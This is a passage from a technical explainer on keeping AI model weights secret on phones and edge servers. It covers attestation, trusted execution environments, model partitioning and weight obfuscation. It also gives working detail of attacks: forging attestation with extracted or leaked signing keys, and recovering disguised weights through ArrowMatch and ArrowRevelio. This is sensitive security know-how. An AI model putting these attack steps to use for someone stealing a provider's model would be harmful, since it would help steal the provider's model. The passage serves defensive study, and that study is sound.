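Software can also change after the check, and some of the evidence describes the device only as it was at start-up. Suppose a phone starts at 8 a.m., malware takes control of the kernel at noon, and the provider asks for evidence at 2 p.m. The nonce proves that the secure hardware signed the evidence after 2 p.m., but the measurements date from 8 a.m., so they still match the expected values. Frequent checks don't help much against this kind of attack unless the device also measures itself while running or restarts before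 each check.

Passing the check also gives no assurance about what the device computes afterwards. Kiri and colleagues note that remote attestation in general certifies only the installed software. Showing that a result is correct requires a proof of execution, which is signed evidence that a particular program ran and produced that output. The Android evidence does not include a hash of the model file, so a phone can pass while running an altered model.

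The verifier may even be wrong about which machine it is talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. An attacker could redirect a connection to a compromised machine while the client believed it had verified a legitimate one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none stopped the attack. The affected server systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately, but a provider releasing a model key has the same problem. Encrypting the model key with a public key in the evidence, as in the example, avoids relying on the connection, but it does not help if the attacker controls the machine that holds the private key.

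The verifier's code can be faulty too. *Breaking Chains*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, described flaws in one company's Android attestation checks, including a systemic problem in Google's open-source library for reading the certificates. The Android Developers documentation warns that an attacker can append certificates to a genuine chain, so the verifier must trust only the first attestation data in the chain, counting from Google's root.

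### Stolen signing keys on servers

All of these checks assume that only genuine hardware holds the signing key. An attacker who has the key can sign false evidence that the verifier will accept as genuine. Researchers have repeatedly obtained such keys from servers since 2025, which matters to a provider whose model runs in a customer's building.

Servers have TEEs that isolate an entire *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. Intel's is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both encrypt the virtual machine's memory so that the server's operator can't read it. An older Intel technology, SGX, protects single programs.

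In the TEE.fail attack, researchers placed a small piece of hardware between a memory module and its slot and watched the encrypted data go past. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple, taking three minutes, though the attacker must also control the operating system kernel. The attack works because the processors always produce the same encrypted result when the same data is written to the same place, so an observer can recognise repeated values and gradually work out a secret. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted the attestation key from an Intel server whose security status was fully up to date, which let them produce valid evidence for software running without any protection.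 They also passed the attestation check for NVIDIA's protected GPUs by presenting evidence from a GPU in another computer.

Two related attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used hardware on the memory connection. On Intel processors, they were limited to third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory, while *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025) also works on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, which use the newer DDR5. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors.

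Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks outside what their products protect against. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, researchers disclosed another physical attack, DDRop, in September 2026, using hardware that costs less than $200, and both companies gave the same answer.

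The manufacturers' position is sensible for a cloud data centre, where guards and locked rooms keep strangers away from the memory slots. With an edge server, the customer owns the room and is one of the people the provider wants to keep out. Chuang and colleagues mention that some operators now check a machine's location or accept only listed processors in secure buildings. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can trust particular devices instead of everything a manufacturer endorses. These measures help the model provider if a trusted hosting company runs the server, but listing a processor doesn't stop a customer from opening the machine that contains it.

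A weakness that came to light in 2026 doesn't require opening the server. AMD's design tries to make sure that old, flawed firmware can't pretend to be new firmware. Each chip contains a secret seed, and the signing key for a firmware version comes from hashing the seed repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer versions. If versions run from 0 to 255, the calculation is roughly

key material for version v = H applied (255 − v) times to the seed

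Version 10 therefore gets the seed hashed 245 times, and version 12 gets it hashed 243 times. Anyone with the material for version 12 can hash it twice more to get the material for version 10, but nobody can reverse the hashes to go from 10 to 12. The seed itself must stay secret. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD servers with SEV-SNP. With the seed, an attacker can forge evidence for any firmware version, including the latest, so requiring up-to-date firmware no longer protects the provider.

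The researchers reported the first part of the attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. The attacker needs control of the server's host software and the ability to replace its firmware. These are hard for an outsider to get, but a customer who owns the server has both from the start. The safest response for a provider is to refuse this generation for on-site models.

Newer AMD servers have had separate problems. Tom's Hardware reported that in April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software-only attack that could also forge the evidence. Mior, a later attack on the same internal data connections, has the same effect, according to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary. Khandelwal explains in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that an attacker needs control of both the server's virtual-machine software and its BIOS,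 the firmware that starts the machine.

All of these attacks are on Intel and AMD server processors. They don't apply directly to phones or microcontrollers, which use different protected hardware.

### Leaked phone keys

The usual problem on phones has been careless manufacturing. Manufacturers used to install attestation keys at the factory in a package called a *keybox*. Google requires them to protect the private keys, and many encrypted the package so that only one particular phone could decrypt it. Some manufacturers or suppliers shipped phones with unencrypted keyboxes meant for testing, according to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*. Anyone who copies such a keybox can load it into another phone, which then produces evidence that looks genuine.

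Sellers offer these keys to people who want their modified phones to pass checks. Google often notices that a key is widely used and revokes it within days or a couple of weeks. A-SIT Plus concludes that leaked keys have surprisingly little effect on most services, since criminals running large campaigns find phishing cheaper. This is convincing for banking apps, but a rival that wants one model needs a leaked key to work for only a single afternoon to obtain the model key.

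Revocation also hurts honest owners. Manufacturers put the same attestation key in many phones so that the key can't identify an individual phone. When Google revokes a leaked key, every phone that shares it fails the check.

Google is replacing factory keys with *remote key provisioning*, in which phones receive short-lived certificates over the internet. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method. Google can revoke one phone's key without affecting others, and Android Developers states that the leaks concern only the older method. A provider that wants more certainty can require the newer method, but this excludes older phones. Phones that launched before Android 7 may produce evidence signed with a key that appears in Android's public source code. Anyone can forge that evidence, so a provider that accepts it as a fallback for old phones has no real check.

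### The owner's objection

A person who buys a phone expects to decide what runs on it, but attestation works only if the owner can't change the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases the owner must not be able to alter the attesting component or extract its keys. The phone therefore contains a component that serves other companies' interests and that the owner can't override. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called such designs "treacherous computing" in 2002.

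A common reply is that the owner is still free to install another operating system and loses only the provider's model, which the provider was never obliged to supply. This is a fair answer for one small provider, much like any other licence condition. It weakens as more services adopt the same check, because an owner who would lose banking, streaming and the phone's AI features by changing the operating system has little choice left.

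In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called owner override. The owner, but not malware, could make the computer send any evidence the owner liked. This would protect owners against malware and against companies that discriminate between programs, but it would make the evidence useless to a model provider, since the owner is one of the people the provider wants to exclude. A better design could not settle this disagreement, because the owner either can lie to the provider or can't.

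Owners can fairly complain that the checks measure the wrong thing. A phone running the manufacturer's system has the boot state "verified" even if it has had no updates for two years, while a phone running a well-maintained alternative system with last week's fixes does not. Providers can reduce this unfairness by requiring recent updates from everyone and by adding the signing keys of alternative systems they have examined to their reference values. Many providers will not do this because it takes some work and probably helps few customers.

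Another objection to checking devices is the loss of privacy. The evidence reveals a device's exact hardware and software, which an attacker could use to choose which flaws to try. If each device signs with its own permanent key, companies could compare signatures and track the same phone across services.

*Direct anonymous attestation* addresses the second problem. The device first proves to an issuer that it is genuine and receives a secret credential. Later it proves to a verifier that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one, so the verifier learns only that the device belongs to a large group. Older Android phones achieve something similar more crudely by sharing keys. With remote provisioning, the certificates change too often for app companies to use them as a lasting identifier, but Google issues them and can presumably still tell the phones apart.

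Anonymity of this kind makes abuse harder to trace, and the provider in the example would gain little from it if customers sign in before downloading the model, because the provider would already know who they are. It can still limit what it learns about their phones by having a separate verifier return only the result, and by deleting the evidence once it has made the decision.

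## Running the whole model in protected hardware

Even after a phone passes the provider's check and receives the model key, the weights are unencrypted in the normal world while the model runs. The simplest remedy is to give the key to a program inside the TEE instead of to the app. The phone stores the 1.5 GB file encrypted, and the program decrypts it into memory that the rest of the phone can't read and does all the arithmetic there. The app only passes in a question and receives an answer. An owner who controls the operating system can copy the encrypted file and read every question and answer, but can't read the weights.

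Phone makers mostly use the TEE for small jobs, such as protecting keys and decrypting copy-protected films. A language model needs far more memory, computing power and code than these jobs do.

### Finding enough secure memory

TrustZone systems usually set aside a fixed amount of secure memory when the phone starts. Siby and colleagues give 16 to 64 MiB as typical for OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world. The file in the example is more than 20 times the upper figure. Permanently reserving 1.5 GB would keep that memory from every other app, even when nobody is using the model.

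Borrowing the memory only while the model runs is slow. TrustZone can protect only eight areas of memory, and each must be one unbroken block, but an operating system scatters its data, so the device first has to move other programs' data out of the way. *TZ-LLM* measured the delay on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer board with a Rockchip RK3588 chip and 16 GB of memory. Getting Llama-3-8B, which takes up 7.9 GB at 8 bits per weight, ready inside the TEE took 11.6 seconds. Clearing the memory took up to 4.2 seconds of that, preparing the inference software took 2.3 and decryption took 0.9. Reading the model file from storage took most of the rest.

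TZ-LLM hides much of this delay by preparing later layers while the processor computes earlier ones. It can do this because a language model uses its layers in the same order every time. For each upcoming layer, the system clears memory, then reads and decrypts the weights. It also loads a saved copy of the inference software's starting state instead of preparing it from scratch. After an answer, it returns memory to the phone from the last layer backwards, which leaves the protected block in one piece. It keeps the early layers for as long as other apps can spare the space, so the next answer can start immediately.

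TZ-LLM loads all of a model's weights, which suits a model that uses all of them for every request. Loading them all would lose much of the benefit of a model that uses only some for each request, such as Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced.

### Reaching the accelerator

The main processor is slow at model arithmetic. Without the NPU, Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds on the Orange Pi to process a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The NPU makes this step 12.5 times as fast. But the NPU and its driver belong to the normal world, where other apps use the NPU for tasks such as photo editing. Moving the driver into the TEE would add an estimated 60,000 lines of code to the trusted computing base, while the TEE's whole operating system has only 17,000. Keeping a complete driver on each side would add 32 milliseconds every time the NPU switched between them.

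TZ-LLM splits the driver instead. The normal-world part keeps the scheduling and power management, and a part of about 1,000 lines in the TEE starts the model's jobs. When it is the model's turn, the TEE driver blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls, waits for any earlier job to finish, and then lets the NPU read the model's memory. If it opened the memory sooner, a job left running by a malicious app could copy the weights. The TEE driver also numbers its jobs so that the operating system can't repeat or reorder them.

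The tests compared four protected models of 1.0 to 7.9 GB with unprotected models that also load from storage for each request. On three sets of realistic tasks, the protected models took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token, and later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Compared with unprotected models kept in memory, the protected models took 2.5 to 3.7 times as long to produce the first token on short chat prompts. Keeping some of the weights in secure memory between requests shortens the wait but leaves less memory for other apps.

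### Giving a virtual machine its own NPU

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoids TrustZone's limits by running the model in a protected virtual machine. It builds on pKVM, a small *hypervisor* in Android. A hypervisor runs beneath the operating system and divides the hardware between virtual machines. Android's main operating system still manages the phone's memory, but pKVM stops it from reading a protected virtual machine's memory and wipes any of that memory the operating system takes back. Because the virtual machine runs ordinary Linux, the chip maker's NPU driver works inside it unchanged.

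The existing protection covered the main processor but not the NPU, which reads memory directly. ASGARD relies on IOMMUs, hardware filters that limit which addresses each such component can reach. The hypervisor controls all the IOMMUs and uses them to let the NPU read the virtual machine's memory while keeping every other component out. It also resets the NPU before anyone else uses it so that no weights remain in the chip.

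On an Android board with the closely related RK3588S chip, six small image and text models ran between 6.1% slower and 1.4% faster than without protection. Early versions were much slower because the NPU interrupts the main processor whenever it reaches an operation it can't perform. Each interrupt goes through the main operating system, which means leaving the virtual machine and entering it again. Moon and colleagues reordered the calculations so that the main processor handles several of these operations at once. For one text model, this cut the exits from the virtual machine from 38 to 20 and the slowdown from 33.9% to 3.3%. One model ran faster with protection, presumably because its unprotected version kept the original order.

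None of these models is close in size to the 1.5 GB file. The four with charted memory use needed between 4 and 55 MB, and the whole virtual machine had 512 MB. When the virtual machine starts with an NPU, ASGARD also holds all of the machine's memory in place, so other apps would be unable to use the memory set aside for a large model for as long as the machine ran.

The trusted computing base includes both the hypervisor and everything inside the virtual machine, because the secrecy of the weights depends on both. The hypervisor grew only from 12,000 to about 14,200 lines. But the contents of the virtual machine, including a closed-source NPU driver, came to 17.4 MB even after the team disabled 471 of the 915 options in its Linux kernel. By comparison, the trusted operating system on Google's Pixel XL phone takes up 1.5 MB.

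### Running existing software in TrustZone

Even a small model may not run in TrustZone without a rewrite. OP-TEE lacks the standard C library and limits each program to one thread. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) work around some of these limits with WebAssembly, a program format that code in more than seventy programming languages can be compiled to. They added a small program to OP-TEE that runs WebAssembly, using an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a board for robots and other machines.

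Their test model was MobileNetV2, an image classifier of 13.6 MiB. OP-TEE couldn't load it as ordinary compiled code because the program was too large, but it ran as WebAssembly. The researchers report a slowdown of about 6%, which compares WebAssembly inside the TEE with WebAssembly on Linux. A provider that now runs ordinary compiled code on Linux would see the time double, from 201 to 408 microseconds, and nearly all of the increase comes from WebAssembly. (The unit is probably milliseconds. MobileNetV2 needs about 300 million multiplications per image, and no processor core finishes that many in 201 microseconds.)

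The system doesn't use the GPU, and the tool that converts models for it supports only about half of the operations in ONNX, a common model format. The version of the WebAssembly software the team chose also takes memory from outside its own allotment, which can leave too little for other programs in the secure world.

The design lets a device work offline. The provider writes a secret key into the chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite and only the TEE can read, so the device can decrypt its model without contacting a server. This method works for a company that builds its own cameras, but not for a provider whose customers buy phones from resellers.

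### Arm's newer architecture

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an addition to its newer processor designs, removes several of these obstacles. It lets a device create protected virtual machines, called *realms*, whenever it needs them, and their size is limited only by the device's memory. The ordinary hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but a much smaller piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, prevents it from reading what a realm contains. *AgenTEE* puts the monitor at about 27,000 lines of code and the hypervisor at 300,000. The TrustZone operating system can't access realms either, although it can access ASGARD's virtual machines.

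GuaranTEE was an early attempt to run a model in a realm. The realm starts from a public software image, and the provider checks the attestation before sending the model over an encrypted connection. Siby and colleagues tested the system on Arm's simulator because no suitable hardware was available. The simulator counts instructions correctly but doesn't measure how long they would take on a real chip. Classifying an image with a 16 MB model took about 1.6 times as many instructions in the realm as in an ordinary virtual machine (362 million versus 222 million). Starting a realm took 27 times as many instructions as starting an ordinary virtual machine, and a larger software image raised this to about 37 times, so the provider should keep the image small. The simulator couldn't produce attestation reports, so the attestation step remained untested.

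AgenTEE also protects several companies' software from one another on the same device. The language model, the program that directs it, and other companies' apps each run in a separate realm and exchange data through memory that the operating system can't read. On a Radxa Rock 5B board that emulates CCA, two models of 437 MB and 773 MB took at most 5.15% longer than when they ran as ordinary programs on the same board.

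That percentage was measured on a slow board. The larger model, a version of Llama with one billion weights, ran on the main processor, so it took 278 seconds to answer a typical chat question without protection and 290 seconds with it. Switching between realms adds little to a five-minute calculation. On a fast NPU, the same switching could take a much larger share of the time, as Moon and colleagues found with their text model. Arm is working on a way for realms to use accelerators securely, but AgenTEE did not test this.

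### Attacks outside the guarantees

Each system protects the weights only if certain software works correctly and the attacker stays within certain limits.

| System | What the provider has to trust | Attacks not covered |
|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | TEE operating system, small NPU driver, inference software, firmware, NPU | physical attacks, side channels, blocking the service |
| ASGARD | hypervisor, all secure-world software, Linux and the NPU driver in the virtual machine | physical attacks, side channels |
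| GuaranTEE | CCA firmware | side channels, refusal to start the realm |
| AgenTEE | CCA hardware and firmware | physical attacks, side channels in the processor |
| WebAssembly in OP-TEE | OP-TEE and other secure-world software | physical attacks, side channels, deliberately caused faults, tampering in the supply chain |

Physical access is the most important gap for theft. TrustZone controls which software and chips can address secure memory, but it doesn't encrypt the contents. Someone who probes the wires between the processor and the memory can therefore read the decrypted weights. In a *cold-boot attack*, the attacker cuts the power and reads what remains in the memory chips before it fades. The wires are hard to reach in many phones, where the memory sits on top of the processor, but often easier to reach on boards like those in the experiments.

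pKVM has the same limit because it is designed to stop software attacks, not physical probing. CCA encrypts realm memory, and Moon and colleagues expect this to stop probing. There is reason for caution, because the server attacks that forged attestation succeeded against encrypted memory.

Side channels also remain open. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered a model's inputs from the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Coral Edge TPU, a small accelerator. This threatens the user's privacy more than the provider's weights. TZ-LLM and ASGARD also reveal something about the model's structure in normal operation. TZ-LLM exposes the sizes of the blocks of weights and the length of each NPU job to the operating system, and ASGARD exposes when the NPU hands work back to the main processor. The TZ-LLM paper suggests hiding the pattern with dummy loads and calculations,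 which would slow the model down.

The inference software can also have flaws. TZ-LLM uses llama.cpp, a popular open-source program, and all its input comes from an app that the attacker may control. A serious bug could therefore expose the weights from inside the TEE, although the TEE's operating system would still keep the attacker away from other trusted programs.

Everything above also depends on the code that starts the phone. The New Indian Express reported in May 2026 that the security company Kaspersky had found a flaw in the boot ROM of several Qualcomm chips used in phones and cars, which could give an attacker full control of some devices. Manufacturers build this code into the chip and generally can't update it.

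### Accelerators that obey the wrong app

The designers of a system that trusts the accelerator need to know whether the accelerator can distinguish one app from another. *Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026) looked for *confused deputy* attacks, in which a malicious app tricks a more privileged component into doing something the app isn't allowed to do. The operating system stops one app from reading another's memory, but an accelerator may not distinguish between apps and may carry out any request it receives.

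*Speed Kills* examined seven accelerators, from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found the attack feasible on six. The affected designs are in more than 128 chips and over 100 million devices. *Speed Kills* also introduced DeputyHunt, a tool that uses a language model to help extract the relevant details of each accelerator.

The finding is most serious for a model that runs unprotected in the normal world. On an affected device, an ordinary malicious app might be able to read the weights through the accelerator without taking control of the operating system.

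TZ-LLM and ASGARD are less exposed, although both use Rockchip NPUs. Both block bad requests with a hardware filter between the NPU and the protected memory, rather than relying on the NPU itself, and take control of the NPU before opening the filter. A malicious app can still submit a job when the NPU is back in the normal world, but the filter keeps the job from reaching the weights. This works only if every path from the NPU to memory goes through the filter. A provider should ask the chip maker to confirm this for each chip, because a design that is safe on one may not be safe on another.

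### Reproducibility and power

Most of these systems are research prototypes, which other teams often can't get to work. In their 2024 review, Nayan and colleagues tried to rerun published defences against model theft. Of the four on their list that keep the whole model in a TEE, two had public code, and the team could reproduce only one, SANCTUARY. More generally, they found that research projects may perform worse on real-world models than the original papers report, and can need a lot of computation and power.

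The five newer systems are open to the same doubts, although ASGARD, GuaranTEE and AgenTEE have public code. None of the five evaluations reports energy use. This is a serious omission for a phone, because decrypting 1.5 GB for each request and moving other apps' data around memory drain the battery even when they add little delay. TZ-LLM measured a slowdown in other apps, whose scores on a standard speed test fell by up to 6.7% while the model was processing a prompt.

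### What the provider can use in 2026

TrustZone is in most phones on sale, but the provider in the example can't simply put its model there. Siby and colleagues explain that manufacturers designed TrustZone for their own services and often restrict what outside developers can install. TZ-LLM also needs changes to the phone's operating system, its NPU driver and the TEE's operating system, which only the manufacturer can make. The provider would need an agreement with each manufacturer.

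If one maker agreed, the cost in speed would probably be acceptable. At the rates measured on the Orange Pi with memory nearly full, preparing the example's file would take about

1.5 GB ÷ 1.9 GB/s to clear memory + 1.5 GB ÷ 2 GB/s to read the file + 0.2 s to decrypt it ≈ 1.7 seconds,

if the phone did these things one after the other. Overlapping them would hide part of this, and a phone with memory to spare could skip most of it by keeping the early layers loaded.

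Some Android phones also support protected virtual machines, but ASGARD's method of giving them access to the NPU is still a research prototype. Moon and colleagues concluded that it could feasibly be brought to Google's Pixel 6, though the hypervisor would have to rely on the secure world to reset the accelerator, which could slow each handover. Without an accelerator, the main processor has to run the whole model. Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds to process its prompt this way on the Orange Pi, so a model with 3 billion weights might need about a minute. A flagship phone would be faster, but probably not fast enough for a chat assistant. According to AgenTEE, outside developers also have limited access to the TEEs on edge devices.

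CCA would suit the provider best because it was designed for ordinary developers and has room for the whole file, but no CCA hardware was on sale when AgenTEE appeared in April 2026.

A provider that sells its own device has more choice of hardware. It can buy a Jetson board today, write a key into its fuses and run a small image model inside OP-TEE, if it accepts the slower processor. For a server in a customer's building, it can buy Intel or AMD machines that support protected virtual machines, with matching NVIDIA GPUs. These easily hold a 1.5 GB model, but a customer with the right equipment could still forge their attestation.

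These options would stop malware and most curious owners, but not necessarily a rival with a laboratory. In the example, most customers' phones can't run the whole model in protected hardware. The 64 MiB that a TrustZone system might offer would hold less than 5% of the file, so many designs try to protect only the most valuable part and run the rest outside.

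## Splitting the model and disguising the weights

A provider that can protect only 64 MiB of a 1.5 GB file has to decide which weights matter most. In *TEE-shielded partitioning*, the TEE runs a small, sensitive part of the model, and the GPU or NPU runs the rest in the normal world. The two sides exchange intermediate results many times during one calculation, so the provider also has to consider what those results reveal.

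### Choosing the part to protect

DarkneTZ, which Mo and colleagues published in 2020, keeps the last layers of an image classifier in TrustZone, because those layers make the final decision. Serdab, from the same year, protects the first layers instead. Both leave the remaining weights readable in ordinary memory.

An attacker can fill in the hidden layers from a public model. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who identifies the architecture, takes a public pretrained model that shares it, and copies every exposed private layer into it. The attacker then uses the protected model to label a small set of inputs, at most 1% as many as its training data, and trains the combined model on those labels. Hiding a few layers gives little protection against this attack, because the public versions of those layers are already close to the private ones.

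Some designs hide individual weights scattered throughout the model. NNSplitter alters about 0.002% of the weights, which would be 60,000 of the 3 billion in the example, and keeps the true values in the TEE. The altered model performs terribly, but *TEESlice* (2024) points out that the untouched weights still reveal a lot.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues choose the part to protect by measurement. They score each tensor, meaning a block of weights such as one matrix in a layer:

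criticality = (contribution to training) × (1 − similarity to the public model's attention)

The provider scores each tensor by multiplying two factors. The first is large if updates to the tensor did much to reduce the model's error during training. The second is large if different parts of an image influence the private and public models' answers, as measured by a technique that highlights those parts. Multiplying the factors avoids wasting secure memory on tensors that an attacker could download. The provider then simulates the theft and protects enough tensors to keep the surrogate's accuracy within about one percentage point of what an attacker would get if the entire model were in the TEE.

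On four models, TensorShield ran 5.85 times as fast on average as designs that protect every layer. But the provider chooses which tensors to protect by simulating one attack, so the protection is only as good as that simulation. If somebody later finds a better attack, the unprotected weights will already be on customers' phones.

A more thorough defense is to retrain the model, as *TEESlice* does, so that the GPU runs public layers and the TEE runs small private slices. An attacker then gains nothing by stealing the GPU's weights, and the TEE encrypts the intermediate results it sends out. The provider has to accept a change in accuracy. In *Amulet*'s tests, retraining raised AlexNet's accuracy on a 100-category image task from 55.6% to 60.1% but lowered ResNet-18's from 74.7% to 71.5%. Both are small image classifiers, so these results are weak evidence of how retraining would affect a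 language model's accuracy.

### Disguising a weight matrix

A provider that doesn't want to retrain its model can disguise all the weights and put them on the GPU. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a matrix X, which holds the values from the previous layer, by a weight matrix W. *Weight obfuscation* replaces W with a disguised matrix O(W). The GPU calculates X·O(W), and the TEE converts the result to XW. The TEE usually also performs the small steps between multiplications, because it can't undo the disguise after operations other than multiplication and addition.

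A useful disguise needs enough structure for the TEE to remove it with little computation, and attackers look for that structure. Adding a fresh random matrix R of the same size to the weights W would hide them very well, but the GPU would then return XW + XR, and the TEE would have to subtract XR. Calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so using the GPU would save the TEE no work.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that seven published schemes use only four building blocks. In the table, X has m rows, one per token, and W is an n × n matrix. The times show how long the TEE takes to recover the result when m and n are both 768.

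| Building block | What the GPU receives | How the TEE recovers XW | TEE's work | Time | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask | W + S, where S is zero almost everywhere | subtract XS | m × non-zero entries of S | 7.4 ms | NNSplitter |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns | subtract (XA)Bᵀ | about 2mnr | 3.1 ms (r = 1) | LoRO |
| Column permutation | WΠ, the columns in a secret order | put the columns back in order | copying only | 4.1 ms | TransLinkGuard |
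| Column scaling | WD, each column times a secret factor | divide by the factors | mn divisions | 0.9 ms | TSQP |

The full multiplication takes 768 × 768 × 768, or about 453 million, multiplications, while undoing a column scaling takes about 590,000 divisions. The GPU still finished the full multiplication in a quarter of a millisecond. The prototype's TEE program ran in Python, so its times are useful for comparing the building blocks with one another but not for predicting the speed of a finished product.

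A designer can combine all four blocks:

O(W) = (W + S + L)DΠ

Here L is the low-rank mask ABᵀ. Zhou and colleagues proved that any sequence of these steps reduces to this form, so adding more of them produces no new kind of disguise. Two permutations in a row are equivalent to one, as are two scalings, and a mask that the TEE adds after scaling equals a different mask added before it.

In a two-column example, the private columns are (3.2, 3.9) and (4.1, −2.8). The TEE multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 5, then swaps them, so the GPU receives (20.5, −14) and (1.6, 1.95). If the input is (1, 2), the GPU returns −7.5 and 5.5. The TEE swaps these numbers, divides by 0.5 and 5, and gets 11 and −1.5, the same results the private columns would have given.

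### Matching columns by direction

The disguised columns look nothing like the originals, but the attacker in the example has the public backbone, which attackers can usually identify from the architecture. The backbone's columns, (3, 4) and (4, −3), are close to the private columns because fine-tuning changed the weights only a little.

The attacker compares directions using the *cosine* of the angle between two columns:

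cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 if the columns point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Multiplying a column by a positive factor changes its length but not its direction, and swapping columns changes neither.

| Column the GPU receives | Cosine with public (3, 4) | Cosine with public (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| (20.5, −14) | 0.044 | 0.999 |
| (1.6, 1.95) | 0.999 | 0.044 |

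The swap is clear from the table. To estimate the factors, the attacker scales each exposed column to the length of its public match, which is 5 in both cases. This gives (3.17, 3.87) and (4.13, −2.82). Each number is within 1% of the private weight and closer to it than the public weight was. The attacker has therefore recovered most of the fine-tuning, which is the part the provider owns.

In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang and colleagues built this idea into an attack called ArrowMatch. ArrowMatch also queries the protected model for a small amount of labelled data and uses it to correct the column lengths. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues showed that five widely used schemes had this weakness.

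### The ArrowCloak repair

The same paper proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, that changes the direction of every column. The TEE picks secret whole numbers k₁, k₂ and so on, and adds up the private columns in those proportions to get one mask vector v. It then scales each private column wᵢ, adds some of v, and shuffles the results:

exposed column = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

The factors pᵢ and qᵢ are secret and differ from column to column. In the example, adding the first column to twice the second gives v = (11.4, −1.7). If p₁ is 0.5 and q₁ is 2, the first private column becomes (24.4, −1.45). Its cosine similarity is 0.55 with its true public counterpart and 0.83 with the wrong one, so ArrowMatch would match it incorrectly.

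To remove the mask, the TEE calculates Xv once and subtracts the right multiple of it from each column of the result. For BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights, Liu and colleagues calculated that this takes 0.2% of the arithmetic needed to do all the protected multiplications inside the TEE. In the original tests, an attacker using ArrowMatch against ArrowCloak did little better than one who had never seen the disguised weights.

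### A hardness argument that did not hold

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as *Learning with Errors* (LWE), a problem that underlies many modern encryption methods. An LWE problem consists of equations of the form

b = As + e (mod q)

A is a public table of random numbers, s is the secret, and e is a list of small random errors. "Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Ordinary algebra would find s quickly without the errors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it when they are included and the settings are suitable.

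ArrowCloak's weights satisfy an equation that looks similar:

public weights = disguised weights × secret matrix + fine-tuning difference

The secret matrix undoes the disguise, and the small fine-tuning difference serves as the errors. But easy problems can also have this form. The equation 7 = 2 × 3 + 1 has a known number, a secret and a small error, yet it is far too easy to base encryption on. A hardness proof must instead show how to turn any LWE problem into an ArrowCloak problem, so that a method for breaking ArrowCloak would also break LWE. Liu and colleagues found no such conversion in the paper.

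They also found that the equation stops balancing when ArrowCloak's argument converts decimals to whole numbers. The conversion multiplies each matrix by a scale factor Δ and rounds, so the product of two matrices is scaled by Δ² while the other terms are scaled only by Δ. Taking remainders doesn't fix the mismatch. LWE also needs A to be random and independent of the errors, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights.

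The failed proof removes the main argument for trusting ArrowCloak against attacks its designers had not tried, although the scheme could still be secure for some other reason.

### Removing the shared mask

Liu and colleagues then broke the scheme with an attack called ArrowRevelio. Each column gets a different amount of the mask, but always in the same direction v. If each column had three numbers and the mask pointed along the third axis, the mask could change only the third number, so the attacker could ignore it and compare the columns by the other two. The same method works for a mask in any direction, once the attacker knows that direction.

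Finding v is easy because it is the sum of hundreds of private columns, which makes it much larger than any one of them, and because almost every exposed column contains some of it. *Singular value decomposition*, a standard calculation, finds the direction in which the columns of a matrix vary most. In the three models where Liu and colleagues measured it, that direction was within 0.032 degrees of v. Under their assumptions, the estimate becomes more accurate as matrices get wider, so larger models are easier to attack.

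After removing that direction from both the public and the disguised columns, the attacker matches them one-to-one by cosine similarity. The attacker then estimates how much each column was scaled and how much mask it contains, and reverses both. This calculation preserves most of the fine-tuning because it starts from the disguised column rather than the public one.

The attack needs no queries or training data. Liu and colleagues tested it on six combinations of model and task, and it recovered 99.92% to 100% of the column correspondences. The three reconstructed classifiers matched the originals' answers on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points. The attack on BERT-base took 11.5 seconds. The reconstructed version of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, was less exact, producing emoji with the right subject but different accessories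 and backgrounds.

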